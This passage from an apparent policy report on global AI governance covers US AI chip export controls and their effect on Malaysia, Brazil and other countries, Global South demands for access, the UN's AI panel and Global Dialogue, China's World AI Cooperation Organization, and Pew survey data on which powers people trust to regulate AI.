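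On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Nvidia, other chip companies and several US allies had lobbied against the rule. That same week President Trump toured the Gulf. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the rule would have let most countries buy over three years. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

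Officials then considered much broader controls. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft rule that would have required American permission for almost every export of AI chips. Foreign operators of the largest clusters would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. Tom's Hardware estimated that this requirement would effectively double the price. The department withdrew the draft in mid-March, about a week after its existence became public, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

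### The rule of November 2026

The current policy took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolishes the three tiers and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports, so Google can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

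The rule also closes a loophole that has let Chinese companies that cannot import the best chips rent them in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply companies from China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

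For a Malaysian company that wants to build a large data centre, the terms have changed as follows.

| Date | American policy | What the company would face |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three tiers | A share of a national allocation of about 50,000 H100s |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the tiers | No national cap |
| March 2026 | Draft rule, soon withdrawn | American permission, and investment in the United States for the largest clusters |
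| November 2026 | Five-country rule | A licence for each purchase, which American rivals do not need |

Washington had grounds for concern. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the company Megaspeed arranged deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. A licence requirement is also milder than a ban. But the Commerce Department issued the rule before inviting comments, so it is already in force while governments have until January to object. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) complains that the rule doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre.

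One country affected is Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Even before the rule appeared, lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres, according to bankers quoted in Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He then asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, because Malaysia had no proper records of its own to enforce the American rule, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported.

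Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that the country would accept the condition that American companies making chips there export them only to the United States. He refused to put similar limits on Chinese or other foreign investors. His government still wants American investment, and he said "we have no other choice" but to accept the American terms if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

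### Who has the computing power

Most developing countries have much less to bargain with than Malaysia. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other businesses and institutions use for AI work. In a dataset of large AI supercomputers from the same year, the research group Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no plausible correction would give poorer countries a large share.

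Africa has nearly 19 per cent of the world's population but, by common estimates, less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity for all purposes. Even at 1 per cent, capacity per person in Africa would be about one twenty-third of the average elsewhere.

A map of data centres can also overstate how much computing power a country controls. A data centre in Johor adds to Malaysia's total, but the company that runs it may be American or Chinese, and its chips may stop arriving if the US government refuses an export licence. India has tried to gain more control by subsidising computing time for its own researchers and start-ups. Its national programme had about 38,000 chips by late 2025, but India still imports them.

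### What governments and scholars object to

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, spoke bluntly about COVAX's legacy at a finance summit in Paris in June 2023. He said that northern countries had hogged vaccines when Africa needed them most, and that Africans had felt like beggars. His complaint was about production as well as late deliveries. In October 2020 South Africa and India had asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid vaccines, tests and treatments so that more countries could make their own. Several rich countries resisted, and in June 2022 the members agreed to a much narrower measure that covered only vaccine patents. South Africa had asked for the means to produce vaccines but was offered donations, and had to wait for them.

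Many governments also object that others write the rules. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Foreigners could not expect a vote on the American chip rules, which are national law, but excluding them would be harder to justify in an international AI body. India's old objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how long resentment over unequal rules can last. The researcher Marie-Therese Png also warns of a "paradox of participation", in which organisations include people from the Global South without changing the arrangements that harm them.

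Another worry is that safety limits will block development. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, consider what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their growth. They compare this with an argument that shaped climate negotiations, that cutting carbon emissions would hold back poor economies. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts from rich countries and none from developing ones, and the US Senate had already declared, by 95 votes to 0, that it would not accept such a treaty. A treaty that limited AI training could fail in the same way, because exempting developing countries would leave room for evasion and refusing to exempt them could keep them out.

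Concern about dependence on foreign AI also arises outside debates over treaties. The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western control of AI hinders local products and leaves the continent reliant on Western software and infrastructure. By her argument, a promise of free access could deepen that reliance. A ministry that ran its hospitals on a donated model would have little reason to pay for a local one, and the donor could later change the terms.

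These critics want different things. Birhane's argument points towards building local systems, while Malaysia's government has been courting Google and Nvidia. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South. He was asking international governance to do more. Kenya and South Africa signed September's call for an institution to control frontier AI.

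Scholars have assessed developing countries' influence differently. Abungu, Malonza and Adan think that India, Singapore, Brazil and some coalitions could have a great deal. Such countries may host data centres where companies train powerful models, supply the workers whose feedback is used in training, or have developers who adapt models that anyone can download. They have also shaped treaties before. A year later, Abungu and different co-authors wrote that most Global South countries have limited bargaining power. The two views are compatible, since the later paper leaves Singapore out of the Global South and deals mainly with poorer, weaker states. If both are right, the countries best able to win concessions may be the ones that need them least.

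### The case for strict control

That later paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), makes the strongest case against treating safety as a rich country's concern. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue that AI able to match people at most valuable work would hit poorer countries disproportionately. Many of these countries have grown by offering cheap labour, including call centres and computer services for foreign companies, and those companies could automate the work and bring it home. AI weapons could make wars deadlier in the regions that already have the most conflict. Where courts and parliaments are weak, a ruler with powerful surveillance and propaganda tools might never have to leave office. If developers lost control of highly capable AI, it could kill many people or even cause human extinction.

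The paper comes from a Canadian think tank and has a Canadian co-author, so it does not represent the views of Southern governments. But its lead authors work on AI and its governance in Africa, and its reasoning does not depend on trusting rich countries. A country with no frontier developer would suffer the full harm of a catastrophe but gets only a small part of the profits from racing ahead. By that reasoning, Kenya should want stricter limits than the United States does.

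One reply is that poor countries also have the most to gain from AI. An AI doctor would help more in a district with no doctors than in Boston, and a five-year delay would lead to deaths there. How much this matters depends on what the limits cover. A ban on the largest training runs would still allow the use of existing models, which many clinics and schools have barely used so far.

The level of the limit matters too. A limit of 10²⁴ calculations, as in both the consortium plan and the draft prohibition, would stop any country with a serious national programme from training a large model. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ would hardly affect most of these countries for years. A country with the 50,000 H100s that the old middle tier allowed, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would reach the lower limit in about 14 hours and the higher one in about 19 months.

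A single limit for everyone is fairer than the three tiers, because it would stop a company in California at the same point as one in Nairobi. But it would let the leaders keep the stronger models they had already trained. A developing country could reasonably support strict control and demand access to those models in return.

### Making the promise credible

It is easy to promise a share of AI before the AI exists. Keeping the promise becomes expensive when the technology turns out to be valuable and scarce. Suppose a joint project promises poorer countries the use of 100,000 chips all year round. At $2 per chip per hour, this is worth

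100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $1.75 billion a year.

If the project would forfeit a $2 billion deposit for breaking its promise, it would do better to keep the promise. But if a shortage pushed the price to $6, the project could gain almost $5.3 billion by keeping the chips for itself, and the deposit would no longer deter it. A fixed penalty therefore fails in a shortage, the same condition that defeated COVAX. The penalty would have to rise with the market price, and even then the recipients might find nothing to buy, just as COVAX had to wait despite having $10 billion.

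Recipients would be safer with chips already on their own soil. In 2021 a country with a vaccine factory could serve its own people first, as India did, and a country with its own data centre could do the same. But Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule applies to later transfers and changes of use inside a foreign country, even when the person who has the chips was not part of the original sale. A chip in Kuala Lumpur is therefore still partly under Washington's control. It also needs software updates and spare parts, and it will be out of date within a few years. Donors would have to promise replacements and exempt the chips from future export controls. An act of Congress would give more assurance than a regulation, because the Commerce Department can issue a new regulation quickly, as it has just done.

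A copy of the model weights would be even harder to take back, which is also the best reason not to hand over the weights of the most dangerous models. The project could instead share the weights of models that had passed safety tests, such as those for diagnosis or crop disease, and offer supervised access to the rest. Recipients would then have a secure claim to the safer models but a weaker one to the most powerful.

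Influenza vaccine contracts are a precedent for an enforceable claim. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu virus samples with the WHO because companies abroad could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to get. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which vaccine manufacturers sign contracts with the WHO in advance. The companies have committed roughly a tenth of their future pandemic vaccine production, supplied as they make it, so the WHO would get its share of each batch without waiting for richer buyers. An AI project could likewise set aside a tenth of each day's computing time automatically. No influenza pandemic has tested the contracts yet, and a government could still stop the doses at its border.

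Others listened to Indonesia because it had something they needed. Countries that host data centres or chip factories could use them in a similar way, opening them to inspectors in stages as the promised benefits arrived. A country with neither would have to bargain as part of a group, and the group might fall apart if its strongest members accepted a private deal.

The terms also need to be precise. In 2009 rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. They first reached that sum in 2022, according to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and much of the money came as loans. Nobody paid a penalty for the delay, and the two sides never agreed on what should count toward the total. An AI treaty could define the benefit in chip-hours, set a delivery date, and let an independent tribunal rule on disputes and pay damages from a deposit held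 outside the host country. MacAskill's plan reserves a tenth of the project's shares for countries in good standing. The offer would be more convincing if a trustee outside the United States held the shares from the first day and an independent tribunal decided which countries were in good standing.

Such safeguards work only while the project's leaders still care about courts, deposits and the loss of cooperation. They might ignore all three once they had a superintelligence. Poorer countries therefore have good reason to insist on receiving a large part of the benefits early, in chips, trained engineers and working models, and to give little weight to profits that would come only after the project succeeded.

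## The UN's AI panel and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Since 2025 the United Nations and China have each offered developing countries a part in governing AI. The United Nations set up a panel of forty experts and a yearly forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which every member state can attend. China set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and has 38 founding members. The United States voted against the panel and drafted a warning to countries that might join WAICO. It did so even though there should be little reason to capture these bodies, since none of them can stop a training run or search a data centre.

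### Forty experts and a list from the Secretary-General

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It evidently did not yet think the AI text worth opposing. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, warned that the bloc's flexibility in the talks did not mean it had compromised its priorities. The bloc wanted help building its members' AI skills, as well as a part in the discussions.

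The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes one report a year summarising existing research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. Its findings are not binding, and under the resolution it should not prescribe policies. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from the month before the resolution passed, limits both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. That limit probably made agreement easier, because governments did not have to discuss their military plans, but it also excludes much of what they fear most about a rival's superintelligence.

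More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended forty of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Two are American and two are Chinese, so the two countries that lead in AI supply a tenth of the members. The IAEA, by contrast, reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

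The limit on nationality makes it hard for one country to pack the panel, but it would be easier to influence the Secretary-General, who draws up the list of members. The Assembly appoints a Secretary-General only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. Guterres's successor will have to propose the next forty members by February 2029, about two years before needing the same governments' approval for a second term. A Secretary-General hoping for that approval might leave out an expert who had embarrassed one of them. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026, when Guterres was in his last year and not seeking another term.

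### The vote of February 2026

The United States had hardened its position by the time the General Assembly considered the forty names for the AI panel on 12 February 2026. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At the February meeting, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

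The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything, so this is plainly wrong as a description of it, but it is more reasonable as a prediction. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change became the scientific basis for climate treaties, and a government that wants no AI treaty has good reason to object before the AI panel gains similar authority.

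Uruguay, which by then spoke for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. It wanted international rules that guaranteed developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning training and technical help, as a "core issue". Paraguay and Tunisia, both members of the Group of 77, did not vote with the group, so even this mild text did not have the support of the whole Global South.

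The vote count also makes support look wider than it was. Only 121 of the UN's 193 members voted, and the 117 in favour were about 61 per cent of the membership. Some of the other 72 may have stayed away, and a few may have lost their vote, as members do when they owe two full years of dues. Their absence doesn't mean they opposed the panel, but the vote doesn't show that every country except the United States and Paraguay backed it.

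Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said the expert had close links with several Russian institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without withholding support from the rest. Ukraine abstained but joined an EU statement that welcomed the panel.

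How much damage a partisan member could do depends on the panel's working rules. One member in forty cannot dictate a report, but under a strict consensus rule any member could hold up a chapter until the others softened it. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Doing so would be more useful than arguing over members' nationalities. An expert who works for an American AI company could have the same conflict of interest, and readers could judge either case better if dissenting members had to publish their objections under their own names.

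### The Dialogue and the debates of 2026

The panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss it with companies, scientists and campaign groups. The resolution limits the Dialogue to two days a year. It scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, because the rules pair a developing country with a developed one. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, but no state has to act on the summary.

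A forum like this offers influence mainly over the agenda. If the chairs give most of the time to access and training, little will be left for dangerous capabilities, and vice versa. China and most developing countries have asked for a focus on access and training. Western governments don't all want a focus on dangerous capabilities, since Washington would prefer the UN to discuss neither subject. Having two chairs from different camps gives some protection against one side controlling the agenda, but if each needs the other's consent, they may settle on a summary with little substance.

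In September, shortly before the General Assembly's annual debate among national leaders, 20 countries and the European Commission called for a stronger institution. They wanted verification that neither the panel nor the Dialogue could do. The Assembly could recommend, by majority vote, the kind of framework Guterres requested in November, but it cannot impose one on the United States.

### Who had been left out before

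Both the UN and China justify their new bodies by pointing to countries that earlier initiatives left out. The usual evidence comes from the UN advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which found that 118 countries, or 61 per cent of the UN's members, were in none of the seven leading initiatives.

The report's other well-known figure is that seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives. One of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, so no country outside that group could have belonged to all of them. The count of 118 countries that belonged to none is more informative, because several of the initiatives were open to a much wider membership, but it doesn't measure how much influence the members had. The 118 included Laos and Cameroon but not China, Russia, Brazil or Indonesia, which had all endorsed the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies.

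A new count would find no country without a forum, because every UN member can attend the Dialogue. Nearly ninety countries and organisations, including the United States and China, also endorsed a declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026. But the countries on the old list have not gained power from these invitations, since neither OpenAI nor the Chinese government has to act on what a delegate from Laos says in Geneva.

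### What WAICO is for

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, and President Xi Jinping announced its creation the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a response to the Global South.

According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), WAICO will harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source software. The RCC is a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, six of which signed on the first day. WAICO's aims include "safe" AI, but its listed functions don't include inspections or limits on training, and none would let members slow a Chinese or American developer.

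China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It gives the organisation's aims and seat, but not how members vote, who pays, how they choose a head or how they can leave, which a government would most need to know before joining.

The voting rule would greatly affect China's power in WAICO. Suppose the 38 founders shared its costs in the same proportions as they pay for the UN. China pays 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, Russia about 2 per cent, Brazil 1.4 per cent, and most of the others very little, so China would pay roughly three-quarters of WAICO's budget. The table compares what China could do under four possible voting rules. The last comes from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China founded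 in Beijing in 2015.

| Possible voting rule | China's share of the votes | What China could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote, simple majority | 2.6 per cent | Neither pass nor block a decision |
| Consensus | Equal to the others | Block any decision |
| Votes in proportion to payments | About 75 per cent | Pass any ordinary decision |
| The division of votes at the AIIB | About 26 per cent | Block major decisions, which need 75 per cent |

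Giving WAICO's members equal votes would look fairest, but China would still have influence through its funding. The United States forced out José Bustani while paying 22 per cent of his organisation's budget, and China might pay more than three times as large a share of WAICO's. WAICO could reduce this influence by capping each member's contribution, but its poorer members would then have to pay more or accept a smaller organisation.

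China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said this showed China's commitment and that it would now work to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported on 9 November. Russia followed on 18 November. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that the Russian government had told its foreign ministry to notify China, which suggests that China's government keeps the official record of who has joined. This is an ordinary job for a host country, and the United States did it for Intelsat.

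### Who joined

About three-quarters of the first 29 signatories came from Asia and Africa. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted twelve Asian and ten African countries, and named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the others. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Ethiopia and Cameroon. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founders, about a fifth of the UN's members.

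Several members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization are autocracies, but Brazil and Indonesia are two of the world's largest democracies. Brazil is also a G20 member with its own ambitions in AI regulation. Vietnam has a long-running dispute with China over the South China Sea and fought a war with it in 1979, so its signature is hard to interpret as obedience. Georgia joined the EU's statement supporting the UN panel in February and signed China's agreement in July.

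Governments also joined for different reasons. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. The Russian newspaper Izvestia, in a page title, called it an alliance that Russia and China had created as a counterweight to the West. Xi had described it as a way to unite the international community. Russia has an obvious use for such an alliance because Western sanctions cut it off from the best chips, but a Tanzanian or Laotian official may only want places on training courses.

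### Why India stayed out

India is the most important Global South country that did not sign. It has more than a sixth of the world's people and was due to host the 2026 BRICS summit. At least six other BRICS members signed: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and Russia. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, suggests that security concerns and India's ties with other countries may explain the decision. This is the writer's inference, not a reason the Indian government gave.

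India is unlikely to want a Shanghai organisation setting standards for its AI when it will not let Chinese companies handle its citizens' videos. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, within weeks of a clash in which Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on the two countries' disputed border. In February 2026 India also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals.

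India is willing to join some organisations that China leads, however. It was a founding member of the AIIB and is its second-largest shareholder, with 7 to 8 per cent of the votes. India knew in advance from the bank's rules what it would get, and it has since borrowed more from the bank than any other member. Border tension alone therefore cannot explain why India stayed out of WAICO. India may see AI as more sensitive than roads and power lines, or it may think the American offer is worth more. It could also be holding out for a larger role, since it hosted its own AI summit and sees itself as a leader of the Global South.

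The Week warns that India will lose influence over the rules by staying out. Whether it does depends on how far WAICO's standards spread. If the 38 members build public services around them, Indian software companies may have to follow rules that India did not help write. India will have lost very little if the organisation mostly runs seminars. India could also join later, although, as at the IAEA, a latecomer might struggle to change the founders' arrangements.

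### Washington's draft letter

*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report of 16 August 2026 carried in The Jerusalem Post, describes a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of an American "AI Opportunity Statement" from June. The department would tell them that they could not belong to Pax Silica while also joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft does not name China, but a US official confirmed the plan to make countries choose a side.

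The draft was undated, Reuters could not find out when the State Department planned to send it, and officials might still have changed it. It is good evidence of what the department was considering, but it is not evidence that 35 governments received an ultimatum. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. It has minerals that both sides want, and the United States had celebrated it in June as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica. A country in this position gains by keeping two suppliers in competition. If it had to choose, it would lose the less valuable offer and the leverage of being able to switch. The letter would change nothing for Cuba, which has no American offer to lose. The pressure would be greatest on countries that had tried to stay on good terms with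 both powers.

Washington has a serious reason for exclusivity. Pax Silica involves joint projects and export controls, and restricted technology might reach China through a member that also worked closely with Beijing. But WAICO's known functions are standards, compatibility and open-source software, which involve few secrets. The United States could refuse to share chip technology with a country without objecting to its delegates attending meetings in Shanghai.

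The United States also urged its allies to stay out of the AIIB in 2015. Britain joined anyway, Germany, France and Italy followed, and the bank started with 57 founding members. WAICO has attracted fewer countries and none of those four. American pressure may not be the main reason for its lower membership, because AI is more sensitive than infrastructure and relations between China and the West are worse than in 2015. WAICO's membership did not shrink after the letter leaked, since China counted 38 founders in November and 37 countries had signed by the end of July.

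Two of those founders, Indonesia and Brazil, came under the American chip rule of November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited chip diversion, not WAICO, as its reason, but officials in Indonesia and in countries that have yet to sign may still wonder whether the rule is connected to WAICO membership.

### China's case and the case against it

China's best argument is that somebody had to offer developing countries more than a chance to speak. The rich democracies wrote most of the early AI principles without them, and the United States then voted against a UN panel that has no power over anyone. Developing countries are among WAICO's founders, so they will not have to fight for seats on a board that others designed, as African states had to at the IAEA. Guterres attended the signing, and in his speech the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI initiative Xi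 launched in 2023 and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their strongest models, which American companies mostly do not do. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if its relations with Beijing go bad, so this benefit is more secure than access through an American company's servers. COVAX's members would have benefited from a similar ability to copy vaccines at home.

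Sceptics can reply that Guterres's presence at a ceremony does not make WAICO part of the UN. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Sceptics can also reply that the open models may not stay open. According to Reuters, Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models. Countries would keep the versions they already had, but these would soon be out of date.

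The training that Xi promised is also modest. He pledged 5,000 places for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, that comes to seven or eight people per country each year. That could matter a great deal to Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, but much less to Ethiopia, which has more than 130 million.

A more basic criticism is that WAICO could serve Chinese companies even if it keeps to its mandate and its officials break no rules. For example, WAICO might write a standard for connecting AI systems to hospital records, and engineers might test it first on Chinese models running on Huawei's chips. A health ministry that adopted the standard would then find Chinese products the easiest to buy and American ones expensive to adapt. An open standard that any company can use would reduce this risk, and WAICO's support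 for open-source software suggests it may favour such standards. The details of its first standards will be better evidence of whether it does than its declarations. Sam Altman's proposed forum could favour American companies in the same way.

Critics should also explain what they would offer instead. Telling Cameroon not to depend on China is little help if it must then depend on the United States, which changed its rules on chip sales several times in two years. A country may reasonably take training from Shanghai, chips from California and advice from the UN panel.

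### Pressure from the host country

Both host countries have put pressure on international organisations or the people who work for them, which gives some evidence about them as hosts even though the new AI bodies have hardly begun.

China's record is most worrying in its treatment of its own citizens. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the police organisation Interpol, flew home from France and disappeared. The Chinese authorities later announced that they were holding him, and Interpol received his resignation. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. He may have been guilty, but China was able to remove the president of an international organisation based outside the country by arresting him, which suggests that it has a strong hold over any Chinese official at WAICO.

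The AIIB is a closer comparison because China founded and hosts it. Both of its presidents have been Chinese, much as the World Bank's have been American. In June 2023 its Canadian communications director, Bob Pickard, resigned and said that members of the Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada froze its ties with the bank. The bank denied his claims, and its internal review found no evidence for them. One former employee's accusation and his employer's denial prove little either way. The bank has continued to lend heavily to India, which would be surprising if it were simply a tool of Chinese foreign policy.

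The United States has also used its position as host of the UN's headquarters to keep people out. Before the General Assembly's September 2025 session, it refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and dozens of his officials, and Abbas had to address the Assembly by video. In July 2025 it imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer who reports to the UN on the Palestinian territories. Like the members of the AI panel, she is an unpaid expert serving in a personal capacity. A panel member who depends on American banks or research grants might keep her case in mind when writing about an American company.

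The panel can protect itself to some extent by meeting elsewhere. Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting, and members can do most of their work online from their own countries. WAICO's staff will presumably work in Shanghai, where they will need Chinese visas, Chinese internet connections and the goodwill of the local authorities. Member states could ask for a second office in another country, such as Brazil or Indonesia, with its own copy of the organisation's records. Staff could also go there if they fell out with the host government.

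### How much a boycott would hurt

The United States can harm the UN panel more easily by withholding money and information than by capturing it. The US share of the UN's regular budget is 22 per cent, and the country owed more than $2 billion in early 2026. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General must support the panel from existing resources, so the panel has no fund of its own. If the UN has to cut staff, the panel could lose the people who organise its evidence and prepare its drafts.

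Information may matter more. American companies could share their unpublished evaluations with the panel whatever their government thought, but those that wanted federal contracts might decide not to. The panel would then have to rely on published research, which its mandate requires it to summarise anyway. Its reports might be later and less detailed, though not necessarily wrong. The two American members can keep working because they do not represent their government.

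An American boycott harms WAICO much less, since China never designed it around American money or technology. The absence of the United States would matter if the members later wanted WAICO to handle safety, because an agreement on dangerous models that left it out could not cover most of the world's computing power, and China would be very unlikely to accept limits that its main rival had not. The Dialogue still lists both countries as members, which is its main advantage over WAICO. But as long as the American government calls the Dialogue an overreach, the delegates in Geneva can do little more than leave a place open for the United States.

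## Whom people in 25 countries trust to regulate AI

Governments chose whether to back the UN's panel or sign WAICO's agreement, but their citizens may not share their views of the great powers. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI. Trust in the United States was far higher in Nigeria, India and Kenya than in most of Europe.

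### How Pew asked

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Pew asked 3,605 Americans the same trust questions in late March. Interviewers spoke to people by phone in most of the richer countries and in person in ten others, including all the African and Latin American countries surveyed.

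Pew asked people how much trust they had in each power to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure, and Pew counted the first two as trust.

| Median of 25 countries (per cent) | Trust | Do not trust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55 | 32 | 12 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| United States | 37 | 48 | 11 |
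| China | 27 | 60 | 13 |

A median is the middle country's figure, which gives India no more weight than Greece. Sixteen of the 25 countries are high-income and ten are in Europe, so these medians mostly describe opinion in rich countries.

### Eight countries of the Global South

The ranking looks different in the eight largest developing countries that Pew surveyed in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

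| Share who trust each to regulate AI (per cent) | United States | China | European Union | Own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79 | 79 | 72 | 46 |
| Kenya | 62 | 61 | 58 | 54 |
| South Africa | 50 | 57 | 42 | 64 |
| India | 64 | 27 | 44 | 89 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 64 | 58 | 74 |
| Brazil | 35 | 32 | 26 | 36 |
| Mexico | 24 | 38 | 35 | 50 |
| Argentina | 35 | 39 | 31 | 33 |
| Median of the eight | 52 | 48 | 43 | 52 |

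Among these eight countries, median trust was highest for the United States and lowest for the EU, out of the three foreign powers. Of the ten European countries, only Hungary had more people who trusted the United States than distrusted it. In France, 71 per cent distrusted it. If people in the Global South generally rejected American control of technology, we would expect the opposite results.

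The African publics and Indonesians leaned towards trusting China too. In Nigeria, 79 per cent trusted the United States and 79 per cent trusted China, so at least 58 per cent trusted both. These people would presumably see little reason to choose between an American forum and a Chinese one, as the State Department's draft letter would have required. In India, by contrast, 64 per cent trusted the United States and 51 per cent distrusted China. Most of those who distrusted China said they had no trust in it at all.

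Latin Americans were much more sceptical. In Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, less than 40 per cent of people trusted any single foreign power, and 60 per cent of Mexicans distrusted the United States. President Trump was threatening Mexico with tariffs during the survey, which may have lowered Mexicans' trust in the United States. But the threats cannot explain why Mexicans also had little trust in the EU.

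Nigerians and Kenyans trusted the United States to regulate AI more than they trusted their own countries. A Nigerian minister who opposed an AI treaty to protect national control would be defending an authority that fewer than half of Nigerians trusted to regulate AI. People in India and Indonesia trusted their own country most by a wide margin, so an intergovernmental body would fit opinion there better than a supranational one.

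### What people had in mind

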